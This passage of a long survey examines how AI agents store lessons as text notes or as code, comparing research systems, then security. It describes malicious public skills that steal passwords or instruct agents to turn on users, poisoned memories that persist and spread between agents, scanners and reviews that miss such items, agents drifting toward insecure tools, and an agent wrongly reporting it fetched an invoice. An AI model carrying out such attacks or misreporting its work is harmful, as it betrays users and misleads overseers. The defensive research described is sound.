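To test whether waiting helps, *Metis* compares this rule with a version that writes code after every task. The version with notes alone, whose accuracy appeared earlier, provides the baseline:

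| | Tasks completed | Tokens to build the store | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 62.3% | 4.96 million | 55,600 | 9.25 |
| Promotion after every task | 63.2% | 11.6 million | 49,900 | 7.68 |
| Promotion after repeated selection | 66.7% | 7.9 million | 54,500 | 8.46 |

Waiting gave the best accuracy and cost about a third less to build than promoting after every task. However, it saved very few tokens compared with notes alone:

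extra tokens to build = 7.90 million − 4.96 million = 2.94 million

tokens saved per task = 55,600 − 54,500 = 1,100

tasks needed to break even = 2,940,000 / 1,100 ≈ 2,700

An agent that did ten such tasks every working day would need about a year to break even on tokens. This calculation leaves out the 4.4-point gain in accuracy, which could easily be worth more than the tokens. It also counts all tokens equally, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the store and GPT-4o did the tasks, so the break-even point in money depends on the price of each model's tokens.

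Notes alone accounted for most of the reduction in token use. The agent used 74,400 tokens per task with no memory, 18,800 fewer with notes alone, and 19,900 fewer after promotion. In this experiment, accuracy is a much better argument for promotion than token use.

Promoting after every task looks better on tokens alone, since it breaks even with notes after about 1,165 tasks (6.64 million extra tokens at 5,700 saved per task). But it completed 3.5 percentage points fewer tasks than the version that waited. *Metis* attributes this to code written after a single task fitting that task too closely. The agent called 41% of the functions when promoting after every task, compared with 56% when it waited.

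The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers tested on AppWorld's development set, which has 57 tasks, so 3.5 points is two tasks. The version that promoted after every task also had a larger library, and an agent with more functions to choose from will probably leave more of them unused even if they are equally good.

On AppWorld's larger test set, the full Metis system completed 60.1% of tasks in the official split, compared with 54.8% for SkillX. When the test included variants of training tasks, the two systems were almost level, at 66.1% and 65.5%. Metis's advantage was therefore mainly on less familiar tasks, where overly specific skills would do the most harm.

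### A person's life as a Python project

Metis keeps facts in text, but facts can also be stored as code. *User as Code* (Bojie Li, 2026) describes an assistant that stores what it knows about its user as a Python program. In one example, a user mentions in March 2024 that penicillin once nearly killed her. Ten months later, she says a doctor has prescribed amoxicillin for a sinus infection. Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, but a search for notes about sinus infections may not turn up an old remark about an allergy.

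The assistant stores both facts as labeled records and writes a rule that compares them. In simplified form:

```
allergy    = Allergy("Penicillin", drug_class="penicillin")
medication = Medication("Amoxicillin", drug_class="penicillin")

if medication.drug_class == allergy.drug_class:
    alert("New drug conflicts with a known allergy")
```

The rule runs whenever the stored facts change, and the warning appears in the context at the start of the next conversation without the user having to ask. The model doesn't have to read the rule, as it would a note, or decide to call it, as it would a skill in Voyager or ASI.

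The program still depends on the model's medical knowledge. The model had to label amoxicillin as a penicillin when it wrote the record. If it had written "antibiotic" instead, the rule would have missed the conflict every time it ran.

The program is built from a written list of facts. After each conversation, a model adds new facts to the list and never deletes any. From time to time, a model rebuilds the whole program from the full list. To answer a question, the assistant can use the program, the list and passages from the original conversations.

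Li compared the system with Mem0 and with MemMachine, which retrieves passages of past conversation, as well as with a model that simply had the whole record in its context:

| | User as Code | Whole record | MemMachine | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts (600 questions) | 78.8% | 79.8% | 72.7% | 29.3% |
| Counting, averaging and similar (100 questions) | 99% | 94% | 43% | 6% |
| Unprompted warnings (40 cases) | 100% | not tested | not tested | 90% |
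| Harder warnings (20 cases) | 85% | 55% | not tested | 80% |

The largest gap is on questions such as how many international trips the user took last year. A system that retrieves only the 20 best matches can't count 200 trips. But the model with the whole record got every counting question right once it could run Python on the data. So the advantage comes from computing over all the records, which an agent can do without storing them as code, as Li acknowledges.

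Storing them as code does save money if the questions keep coming. With 500 records, building the program cost about 10 cents, and each question then cost 0.14 cents. Loading the full record and running Python on it cost 3.8 cents per question. The program paid for itself by the third question:

10.2 / (3.8 − 0.14) ≈ 2.8

Ordinary recall depended mostly on the text. In a test with 300 questions, withholding the written facts from the answering model lowered accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, while withholding the program lowered it by 1.3, which could be chance. The warnings are better evidence that the code helps, since the system caught only 21 of the 40 standard cases without its precomputed alerts. Even on warnings, the full system caught only four more cases than Mem0 on the standard set and one more on the harder set.

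### Facts as functions

*Memory as Code* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2026) turns each fact into its own function. Calling the function returns the fact, an identifier and a pointer to the conversation it came from. The system also records when one fact replaces another. If Joanna leaves banking to become a teacher, the store keeps both facts and links the newer one to the older.

Other functions use these links. One returns Joanna's whole career. Another looks for her current job among the facts that no later fact has replaced. If there is exactly one, it returns that fact, and otherwise it reports that the answer is unresolved. The agents playing wa30 had nothing like this for their contradictory notes about the player's width.

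When the system receives a question, a model sees descriptions of the functions that look relevant and writes a short program that combines those functions. The harness checks and runs the program, and a model uses the results to write the answer. The program can include branches, such as searching more conversations if the first search finds too little, so the model usually needs to plan only once.

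On LoCoMo, the benchmark behind the recall scores in the table above, the system scored about 87% with each of three models. Its lead over the best competing system was 11.9 percentage points with Qwen3.6-27B, 7.5 with ChatGPT-5.6-Luna and 3.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 15.91% gain in the abstract is the largest of these leads, expressed in relative terms. On LongMemEval, which has longer histories, the system scored 74.6%, compared with 68.4% for Mem0.

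Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What the system has | LoCoMo score |
|---|---|
| Extracted facts and one fixed search program | 72.7% |
| Facts as functions, with links between them, and the same search program | 80.8% |
| Facts as functions, with a new program for each question | 87.4% |

The first step adds 8.1 points, but it adds links and indexes along with the functions. A text store can also track which facts are out of date, as Metis does, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of code from the benefit of better organization. The second step adds 6.6 points and is clearer evidence for programs, though the agent writes these programs for one question and doesn't keep them.

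This system's 87% can't be fairly compared with User as Code's 78.8%, because one system's scores can differ between test setups by much more than that gap. Mem0 scored 29.3% in Li's test and between 75% and 80% in Zeng and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. Li attributes part of Mem0's poor result to the answering model and the database in the test setup.

### Revising instructions and scripts together

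An agent can also rewrite the text and code of a skill as one unit. In *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), each skill is a folder with a `SKILL.md` file, helper scripts and prompts. The agent picks a skill for each task and can write a new one if none fits. When the agent gets a task wrong, a language model reads the record of the attempt, decides which skill contributed most to the failure, and edits that skill's files. If a skill's success rate falls too low, the system rebuilds it with a different approach or writes a new skill.

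Each revision has to pass a test. A model makes up a task, the agent carries it out using the revised skill, and a judge scores the result. If the skill fails, the system restores the old version. The test covers mistakes in both the instructions and the scripts, but it has the usual weakness of tests that a model invents for itself.

The agent began with five basic skills, such as web search, and used Gemini 3.1 Flash as its fixed model. It practiced on questions from GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, and the judge had the correct answers. The comparison is with a version that could select and use skills but not revise them or add new ones:

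| | Skills after practice | New questions answered, skills revised | New questions answered, skills not revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (65 test questions) | 41 | 66.0% | 52.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (342 test questions) | 235 | 38.7% | 17.9% |

The agent plausibly improved on Humanity's Last Exam because the questions fall into only eight subjects, and a skill it improved on one biology question often came up again on another. The GAIA result is harder to explain. *Memento-Skills* reports that most of the skills the agent improved during practice never came up in the test, yet the agent answered about nine more questions correctly. Neither result shows whether the scripts or the instructions mattered more, because the agent always revised them within the same folder.

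### One way to read, two ways to write

Kang (2026), in *Memory-Skill Isomorphism*, argues that if instructions, facts and scripts can share a folder, an agent may not need separate systems for memory and skills. Kang therefore stores an agent's memory as another skill. The skill's description, which is always in the context, holds the most important reminders. `SKILL.md` holds a longer index and rules for maintaining the memory, and reference files hold the detailed lessons. The agent finds and opens this memory the same way as any other skill.

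Writing is where Kang thinks the shared system has to split. History should only grow, because a record of what happened is evidence for later decisions:

H_{t+1} = append(H_t, e)

Here H_t is the history at time t and e is a new event. The agent's current instructions and indexes, S_t, should instead change as it learns, with a check on every change:

S_{t+1} = validate(f(S_t))

The function f is whatever revision the agent proposes. If the revision fails the check, the old version stays.

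S and H can each contain both text and code. A written procedure and a script both belong in S because they specify how to do a job now. A log of last year's invoice downloads belongs in H, whatever its format.

Kang's evidence for the design is very limited and comes from one deployed system. On one task, chosen because the agent had failed it before, the agent failed all six earlier runs without the relevant lesson and one of 16 runs with it available. This suggests the lesson helped, but gives little evidence on whether storing it as a skill mattered. When Kang compared this form of storage with ordinary retrieval, the agent applied the lesson in 8 of 10 runs with each, and the uncertainty allows for a true difference of up to 45 percentage points in either direction.

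Kang did not record whether the agent opened `SKILL.md` or the reference files in the 16 runs with the lesson. In a separate experiment that did record this, the agent opened none of these files in 16 runs of the same task, so the short description alone may have produced the lesson's effect. The system had four routes for writing to the store, but the log meant to track changes covered only one. Kang says the "isomorphism" is a matter of definition, because the design matches five things a memory needs with five things the skill format offers.

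Li's experiments with User as Code give better support for the two writing rules. A version that stored facts in a growing written list answered 75.7% of recall questions. One that kept a single program and rewrote it after every conversation answered only 65.7%, because each rewrite lost some earlier facts. A third version, which kept the list and rebuilt the program from it, answered 78.0%.

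## Mistakes and tampering in stored text and stored code

Suppose the first file on the supplier's "Documents" page in October was the invoice. The agent concluded that it always would be, and could save this as a note ("The invoice is the first file in the list") or as a line in `download_invoice` that clicks the first file. In November, the first file is a payment reminder.

### A wrong note and a wrong program

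An agent with the note still looks at the page, so it may notice the word "Reminder" and take the second file instead. The mistake then does no harm. If the agent uses the function, it gets the reminder and may well report that it has the invoice. The function that collects twelve invoices for the tax return makes the same mistake in every month that has a reminder.

*Metis* uses this difference to argue for storing lessons as text first. At worst, a bad note is a suggestion that the model disregards, while a bad program repeats its error every time it is called. Since stored programs call one another, the error also reaches every program built on the faulty one.

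A model disregards a false note only if it has reason to doubt it, and often it has none. One agent filed a guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and went on relying on it. Programs, by contrast, often fail visibly. For example, if the supplier renames "Documents", `download_invoice` stops with an error at the second click. Programs that finish normally but give the wrong result are more worrying.

El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, measured how well agents perform with outdated notes on 180 tasks in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. They tested two agents that store their lessons as text, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, and their own agent, also called SKILL.nb, which stores both text and code. The agents learned on an old version of the site, then attempted the tasks on a much newer version without being able to update their notes. For comparison, each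 agent also started with no notes on the new version and learned as it worked.

| Tasks completed on the new version | Starting from nothing | With what it learned on the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The old notes often relied on button identifiers or page layouts that had since changed. The agents that started from nothing could write notes suited to the new site, so part of the loss must come from lacking good notes rather than from following bad ones. The comparison can't separate the two effects, but a loss of 11 to 14 points makes it unlikely that models simply ignore bad notes.

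A false note can also produce its own evidence, as Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. Suppose the invoice agent has a false note that the supplier sends no invoice in August. The agent doesn't look for one, so the August record shows no invoice, and the reflector writes a second note that agrees with the first.

Once someone finds a mistake, it may be easier to fix in code than in notes. Fixing the function `download_invoice` fixes every program that calls it. A false note may have been merged into other notes or shaped their conclusions, and unless the store tracks which notes depend on which, someone has to search for the affected notes.

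### Code with instructions to fall back on

SKILL.nb did well on the new GitLab because it stores each workflow as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. Every step has a short statement of its purpose and a procedure in words, and some steps also have a program.

Each step also has two gates, automatic checks on what the agent can observe before and after the step. If the step is to open the invoice list, the first gate might check that the page has a "Documents" link, and the second might check that a list of files is open. If the first gate fails, the agent tries a local repair. If the program can't pass both gates, the agent follows the written procedure. If that fails too, it works from the purpose alone, so a renamed link breaks one program without stopping the whole workflow.

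El Hattami and colleagues call their approach selective formalization. A step gets a program only after enough past runs support it, and loses the program if it needs too many repairs. SKILL.nb considers retiring an entire workflow when this number gets too high:

repair burden = average over all steps of min(1, tokens spent repairing the step / tokens spent on the costliest past repair)

The cap at 1 limits how much one troublesome step can count against the whole workflow. In a workflow of four steps, one step can raise the burden by at most 0.25.

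The system sets its thresholds from old logs. It picks the cheapest threshold that would have kept harmful changes within a fixed limit, using a cautious estimate of how often they occur. A short record without failures is weak evidence of safety, since three changes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 47% at the 95% level. Crossing a threshold only starts a review, and the stored workflow changes after the new version passes validation.

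On WebArena-Verified, a later edition of WebArena, SKILL.nb completed 53.7% of tasks, compared with 49.8% for ReasoningBank. The gap widened when agents had to reuse what they had saved:

| | Still worked in three repeats | Later failures repaired | Regressions after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 91.7% | 72.9% | 4.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 76.2% | 63.0% | 15.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 71.6% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

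The repeats used reworded tasks and different starting pages. A regression here means that an update broke something that had worked.

El Hattami and colleagues also removed parts of SKILL.nb and tested each version on 258 hard tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed | Regressions after updates |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| Text only | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| Code only | 31.0% | 14.7% |
| Text and code, without gates | 32.6% | 18.6% |
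| Steps never go back from code to text | 34.1% | 12.4% |

Code alone caused more regressions than text alone, as expected from the argument in *Metis*. But the version with both forms and no gates had the most regressions, so the gates seem to matter more than the choice between text and code. The differences in tasks completed are small (5.1 points is 13 tasks).

A gate that checks only whether a PDF arrived would still pass the payment reminder.

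### What each check can catch

Most of the checks people use on stored programs have some counterpart for notes, but the counterpart is usually weaker:

| Check | On a program | On a note |
|---|---|---|
| Run it in isolation | Reveals what it does with the inputs tried | Not possible; a trial task shows only how a model used the note that time |
| Compare it with the record | Replaying an old task can expose a wrong result | Can expose a false claim, but not one that has since become false |
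| Scan for suspicious patterns | Finds familiar kinds of harmful code, with many false alarms | Harder, because the same instruction can take many wordings |
| Limit permissions | Limits the damage | Also limits the damage, since a misled model still has to act through the harness |
| Keep old versions | Restores the earlier program | Restores the earlier note, but not other notes based on the bad one |

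Limited permissions work even when nobody has spotted the problem. If the invoice agent can reach only the supplier's website and one folder, neither a bad note nor a bad function can make it send the firm's bank details elsewhere. But installing a public skill typically lets it do everything the user's own account can do, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

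Tests are poor at catching a program that does its job and also does something else. Liu and colleagues show a public skill that offered to do arithmetic but also contained code giving an outsider control of the user's computer. Testing its arithmetic wouldn't reveal that code. Hermes, an open-source assistant that Lin and colleagues examined, reviews skills before sharing them with other agents. The review checks formatting and syntax but not what the code would do, so a harmful skill passes if its formatting and syntax are correct.

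Checking items one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. A skill that reads files and a skill that sends email may each be safe alone, but an agent with both can leak a private document.

### Harmful skills in public collections

According to *SkillProbe* (2026), *Agent Skills in the Wild* found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of the skills it studied from two public marketplaces, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely as other skills to have one. These figures include careless mistakes as well as deliberate harm.

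To find the deliberate cases, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They first searched the scripts for suspicious patterns and had a language model read the instructions. They then ran every flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and watched what it did. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each skill that behaved suspiciously.

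| Stage | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Flagged from their text or code | 4,287 |
| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 |

The 157 confirmed malicious skills amount to about one skill in 630. The true number is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues ran only the flagged skills and limited each run to 60 seconds. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the confirmed cases, so there were far fewer attackers than malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

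Reading skill files without running them was a poor way to identify malicious skills. At most 1.1% of the skills that the best such method flagged were malicious, compared with 99.6% when the researchers also checked behavior. Much ordinary software reads passwords and contacts other computers, so the code alone often doesn't show whether a skill is malicious.

Most of the confirmed malicious skills either used code to steal passwords and similar data or used written instructions to turn the agent against its user. Skills that did one were less likely to do the other. A scanner that reads only scripts would miss many of the skills that rely on written instructions.

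Other counts from 2026 vary a lot:

- *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an archive of ClawHub, a large public marketplace. Its researchers hadn't had time to review everything their detectors flagged.
- *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 from ClawHub. Most came from a few large campaigns, with aims such as password theft that are familiar from other public software collections.
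- *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and reports 82 that hid harmful behavior inside something that looked useful. People reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills. Many of the others made no attempt to hide, and even had words like "stealer" in their descriptions.

These numbers can't be combined into an overall rate because the studies used different collections and definitions, and *Technical Report* counted copies republished under new names as separate skills.

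Marketplaces now scan skills themselves, and their scanners flag far more. *Context Matters* (2026) found that these scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Either malicious skills are very common or the scanners raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues' results make false alarms the more likely explanation, though they studied other registries.

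Scanners often flag different skills. Cao and colleagues compared two of them on ClawHub's software engineering skills. Both flagged 19.6% of the skills, VirusTotal alone flagged another 11.4%, and SkillSpector alone another 17.3%. At least one scanner therefore flagged nearly half the skills, but both flagged only about two fifths of those. Cao and colleagues found that where the results differed, VirusTotal had mostly flagged risky code, while SkillSpector had more often flagged instructions that were too broad or access that wasn't justified in the skill. Using both scanners catches more kinds of risk, but someone then has to sort through the alerts.

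### Harm that outlasts the attack

Researchers can download public skills and count the bad ones, but they can't do this with agents' private memories. Most evidence on poisoned notes therefore comes from experiments, which show little about how common such notes are in practice.

Lin and colleagues' paper mainly analyzes how such harm could last and spread. An attacker who misleads an agent once affects only one task if the agent keeps nothing between tasks, but if the agent saves what it learned, the false lesson can return in later tasks with no further effort from the attacker, and can reach other agents that use the same store. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a review of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this a qualitatively new risk. They argue that developers can undo a bad change to a model's weights, whereas a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads. The contrast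 is a little unfair, since a library can keep old versions too, although restoring them doesn't fix the copies that other agents have already made.

To test their analysis, Lin and colleagues gave 40 harmful inputs to Hermes and to another open-source assistant, OpenClaw. Both ran on GPT-5, and the researchers repeated each case three times. Hermes writes skills from its conversations without asking anyone. By default, its scanner checks only skills installed from outside.

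| Route into the store | Inputs blocked |
|---|---|
| Hermes writes the skill itself, with no scan | 0 of 40 |
| Hermes installs the skill after a scan | 1 of 40 |
| OpenClaw puts the proposal in a queue for the user's approval | 40 of 40 |

The scanner flagged three other cases in some runs but did not stop them. Eleven of the 40 cases targeted Hermes's memory, and the scanner did not fully block any of them.

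The test counted an attack as successful once Hermes had saved the result, whether or not it caused harm in a later task. OpenClaw's perfect score means only that nothing entered the store without approval. It doesn't show whether a busy user would have refused all 40 requests. It does show the value of a check that covers every route into the store, since Hermes's scanner didn't check the skills that Hermes wrote for itself.

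Lin and colleagues also divide agents into five components and five stages of learning. They judge, without measuring it, that 17 of the 25 combinations face critical threats with no effective defense. Their own result with a simple approval queue suggests that this judgment is too pessimistic.

Lin and colleagues support the same distinction as *Metis*, using the fact that OpenClaw stores what it learns as data. A malicious entry in OpenClaw can bias what the agent retrieves but can't run by itself, while in Hermes the same input can become a working program. The harm is therefore less direct in OpenClaw, though this difference matters less if the agent that reads the entry can run code anyway.

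Harmful items can also spread by crossing between the two forms. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a poisoned note in one agent's private memory can move into a shared memory and influence an agent that never met the attacker. It describes a similar route for code, based on *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that build their own libraries. An agent retrieves a malicious program while working on a new task, imitates it, and saves the result, which can serve as an example for later programs. The code spreads because a model reads it as it would read a note. Deleting the original does not remove the programs derived from it, so the survey argues that systems should record where each item came from and send corrections along the same paths.

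These problems can arise without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose own learning led them to harmful behavior that nobody intended. Lin and colleagues report that in this study, agents using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 wrote and reused tools with security weaknesses in more than 76% of cases. Those models are old now, but stronger models could have the same problem, because an agent that judges its tools only by whether they finish the task has no reason to prefer safer ones.

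Notes can drift the same way. If an agent keeps the notes that most often help it finish tasks, a warning such as "never run a stranger's code outside isolation" may rarely prove its worth and eventually drop out. Lin and colleagues illustrate how small losses add up. If each round of learning made an agent 1% less likely to follow its safety rules, then after 50 rounds the remaining share would be

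0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

or a loss of about 39%. The 1% is invented, and real losses needn't all go in the same direction. But an auditor who compared each version only with the one before would see almost no change, so some comparisons have to reach much further back.

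## Whether storing code is closer to self-modification than storing notes

An auditor comparing versions of an agent has to decide what counts as a new version. After October, the invoice agent has the same model and harness, plus either one more stored sentence or one more stored function. Some definitions of self-modification exclude nearly every existing agent and others include nearly all of them, so whether the invoice agent has modified itself depends on which definition the auditor uses.

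### Definitions from strict to wide

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the strictest account of self-modification. It sets out a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. One part of the program interacts with the world. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for a change to the program and a proof that making the change now would bring more expected reward, over the rest of the machine's life, than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the change, which can replace even the proof searcher.

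The changes can be small. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the fridge is empty at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off, so it changes its policy to do that and leaves the details for later. It can even change its own goals if it can prove that the new ones are better by the standard of the old ones. The design's main limitation is that the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove.

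For Schmidhuber, a machine modifies itself when it changes its original software, for example so that it starts running experiments, but not when it saves something for later. He treats regularly storing memories of past events as part of that software's ordinary operation. One version of the proof searcher also keeps programs that solved earlier proof tasks, and calls or adapts them for new ones. This is effectively a skill library, and it too is part of how the original software works.

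Schmidhuber also has a looser definition that doesn't require proofs. A learner's policy is the set of its parts that can change, and its learning algorithm is whatever changes them. He calls the policy self-modifying if it includes parts of the learning algorithm, because the learner can then change how it learns. Some of his earlier systems had such policies, and they kept a change only if reward had come in faster since they made it. Voyager doesn't meet this definition, because its library grows while its procedures for proposing tasks and for writing, judging and retrieving programs stay the same.

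Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their review of recursive self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves as measured by a fixed external standard, such as a set of tests. In open-ended self-improvement, it also changes the standard or the process that produces the improvements.

The widest definition is in a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote 23 years after the first Gödel machine paper. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a pair, 𝒜 = (θ, Σ). Here θ is the model's weights, and Σ is everything around the model, namely its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Self-improvement is then any lasting update that comes from the agent's own activity:

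𝒜_{t+1} = U(𝒜_{1:t}, E)

E is what the agent produces by working, such as a record, a critique or a proposed edit. U turns this into a lasting change, which can also depend on all earlier versions of the agent. The definition excludes anything that disappears when the task ends, such as the current context.

Ren and colleagues call it direct self-modification when an agent edits its own prompts, memory or tools. Training on the agent's own output is indirect, because an outside procedure changes the weights. In that respect, an agent that saves a sentence to its memory is closer to self-modification than one whose developers retrain it on its own output.

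| Definition | What has to change | Does saving a note or a function count? |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any part of the software, after a proof of benefit | Neither |
| Self-modifying policy | How the system learns | Neither, if the way it learns stays fixed |
| Open-ended self-improvement | The standard or the machinery of improvement | Neither, if both stay fixed |
| Ren and colleagues | Anything that outlasts the task | Both |

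None of these definitions puts the boundary of self-modification between notes and code. The narrowest, based on the Gödel machine, excludes every agent described so far, and the widest includes an agent that writes down a customer's birthday, so neither is much use for sorting agents.

### Where two overviews place skill libraries

Chen and colleagues count both memory stores and skill libraries as parts of the harness. They think bounded refinement starts to become open-ended self-modification with skill libraries, because saved skills last and accumulate, while a corrected answer is gone when the task ends. Notes also last and accumulate, so this reason applies equally to them. They also note that agents' autonomy is still modest in practice, since usually only one component changes, inside a sandbox, and the change is evaluated on a fixed benchmark.

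An agent can change its later behavior by adding skills to its library and still not get better at its work. According to the same review, skills written by people raised pass rates on SkillsBench by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models gave no measurable gain.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, ranks the ways an agent can change itself. In shortened form:

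| What the agent does | How long the change lasts | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses or combines existing skills | One session | Low |
| Writes new skills into its library | Until someone removes them | Medium |
| Edits its own system prompt | Until someone changes it back | High |
| Updates its weights or redesigns its own structure | Permanently | Very high |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model reads before everything else. Roitman places Voyager at the safe end because Voyager's programs are stored outside the model, where people can inspect and remove them.

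These ratings are one author's judgment. They place editing the system prompt, which shapes every decision, as riskier than writing code that the agent calls now and then. Ordinary notes have no row of their own, but some would probably belong with the system prompt. ACE's playbook, for example, is in the context at every step, so adding an entry has much the same effect as editing the standing instructions. A note that a search brings up twice a year has far less influence.

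### Five questions about a note and a function

Since the definitions don't separate notes from code, it helps to ask narrower questions. The table compares an ordinary note with a function made only of actions the agent already has:

| Question | Note | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change the policy? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it widen what the agent can reach? | Not in principle, and somewhat under a limit on steps | Not in principle, but often a lot under a limit on steps |
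| Does it run without the model rereading it? | No | Yes |
| Do items build on one another? | Loosely, when a model rewrites them | Exactly, through calls |
| Can it alter the harness, or how later items get in? | Only if a model that manages the store reads it | Only if it can reach the harness's files |

### Changing the policy

The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) writes the policy of an agent that has retrieved a lesson L as

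π_effective(a | s) = π_θ(a | s, m, L)

where a is an action, s the situation and m the rest of the agent's memory. The lesson might be that a service rejected a request because the date was in the wrong format. The weights θ are the same as before, but the agent is now more likely to write the date correctly.

Storing a function also changes the agent's policy, by adding an action that previously had zero probability. But it can have less effect than a new sentence in a note, because the agent goes on clicking as before if the model never calls the function.

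### Reaching new outcomes

A saved program can't open a page, file or account that the agent couldn't already reach, provided every line is either an action the agent already has or a call to an earlier program of the same kind. If each call is replaced with the lines it stands for until no calls are left, the result is a series of actions that the model could have chosen one at a time. Loops and conditions only determine which action comes next, and the model could have made those decisions as well.

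Roitman argues that an agent can't exceed its original scope if it writes skills only with approved tools, and relies on this as a safeguard. But Roitman also warns about a customer service agent that writes itself a "send bulk email" skill. If the agent could already send one email, this skill only repeats a permitted action in a loop. The agent can still now do something its designers never intended, because the safeguard limits the kinds of actions it can take but not how many times it can take them.

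That matters because agents normally work under a limit on steps. Wang and colleagues stopped their web agents after 50. With the same limit, the invoice agent could download this many invoices in one task:

| Largest action available | Steps needed | Invoices within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A click | 4 per invoice | 12 |
| `download_invoice` | 1 per invoice | 50 |
| `download_year`, which calls `download_invoice` twelve times | 1 per 12 invoices | 600 |

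A note also saves steps, because the agent doesn't have to search for the right page. But only a function can reduce the agent's work below four clicks per invoice. The same applies to limits on time or money, if running the function is faster or cheaper than choosing each click.

The argument fails if the program contains anything beyond the permitted actions. Alita, for instance, can gain new abilities from the software it installs. By contrast, an agent that can run any Python code from the start can already do most of what a computer can do, so saving a function adds little to its abilities.

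Notes can also extend an agent's reach in practice. If the agent saves a password, it can log in next month to pages it would almost certainly never have reached by guessing. The password adds no new kind of action, since the agent was always allowed to type. But for a firm worried about where its agent can go, the saved password is a bigger change than `download_invoice`.

### The arithmetic of fewer steps

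Fewer steps also mean fewer chances to go wrong. In the address-change task, the agent took 27 steps with written procedures and 4 with functions. Suppose that each step works 97% of the time, that failures are independent, and that a single failure ruins the task. The chances of success are then

0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.44

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how reliable each step is:

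| Reliability of one step | Success in 27 steps | Success in 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 66% |
| 97% | 44% | 89% |
| 99% | 76% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99.6% |

For a very reliable model, functions make little difference on a task of this length. At 99.9% reliability, both versions of the task would have to be about thirty times as long for the gap to be as large as it is at 97%.

The calculation is too kind to code, because it assumes that a whole function call is as reliable as one click. A step can fail because the model chose the wrong action, or because the website didn't respond as expected. A function removes many of the model's choices, but it still has to make the clicks. Suppose both kinds of failure are equally common, so that choices and clicks each succeed about 98.5% of the time. If the four calls make the same 27 clicks, the task needs 4 good choices and 27 good clicks:

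0.985⁴ × 0.985²⁷ ≈ 0.63

That is still better than 44%, but a long way from 89%. If every failure came from the website, the functions would have no advantage at all. (The real functions probably made fewer than 27 clicks, since each call replaced three to six steps.)

The assumption that any failure is final also makes the agent that works step by step look less reliable than it is, because that agent can notice that a click did nothing and try again. A simple function either stops or carries on regardless. In the actual experiment, the agent with written procedures finished the task.

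Even so, four function calls are more likely to all succeed than 27 steps that each work 97% of the time, as long as each call works more than about 81% of the time (0.81⁴ is about 0.43, and 0.97²⁷ is about 0.44). A function that has passed a good test should be that reliable, but one that copies the mistakes of a single run may not be.

### Running without the model

The clearest difference between the two is that a function, once called, runs without further input from the model, so the model has little control over it. In another way, though, a note is more intrusive. A function runs only if the model calls it, but the harness can put a note into the context even if the model didn't request it. The model then can't avoid reading the note, though it can disregard it.

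The allergy rule in User as Code is more independent of the model than either, since it doesn't even wait for a call.

### Building on earlier items

`download_year` is short because it can call `download_invoice`, which already exists. One call to `download_year` makes 48 clicks, and a function that called it ten times would make 480. The way skills build on earlier skills is the best reason to compare skill libraries with recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

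Notes build on one another more loosely than code does. When Agent Workflow Memory built its zip code procedure on an earlier one, it produced a longer text that the model still had to follow line by line. The two procedures stayed separate, so correcting one wouldn't correct the other.

Agents often don't use the advantage code gives them, as the abandoned scripts in ARC-AGI-3 showed. The comparison with recursive self-improvement is also incomplete, because `download_invoice` makes the next invoice function easier to write but doesn't make the agent any better at writing functions.

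### Changing the harness and the rules for later items

Ren and colleagues distinguish object-level skills from meta-level ones. An object-level skill acts on the task, as `download_invoice` acts on the supplier's website. Saving such a skill changes the agent, but running it does not. A meta-level skill acts on the agent, for example by writing a new tool, rewriting a prompt or reorganizing the memory. If the agent can also improve that skill, it can improve the procedure it uses to improve itself, which meets Schmidhuber's definition of a self-modifying policy.

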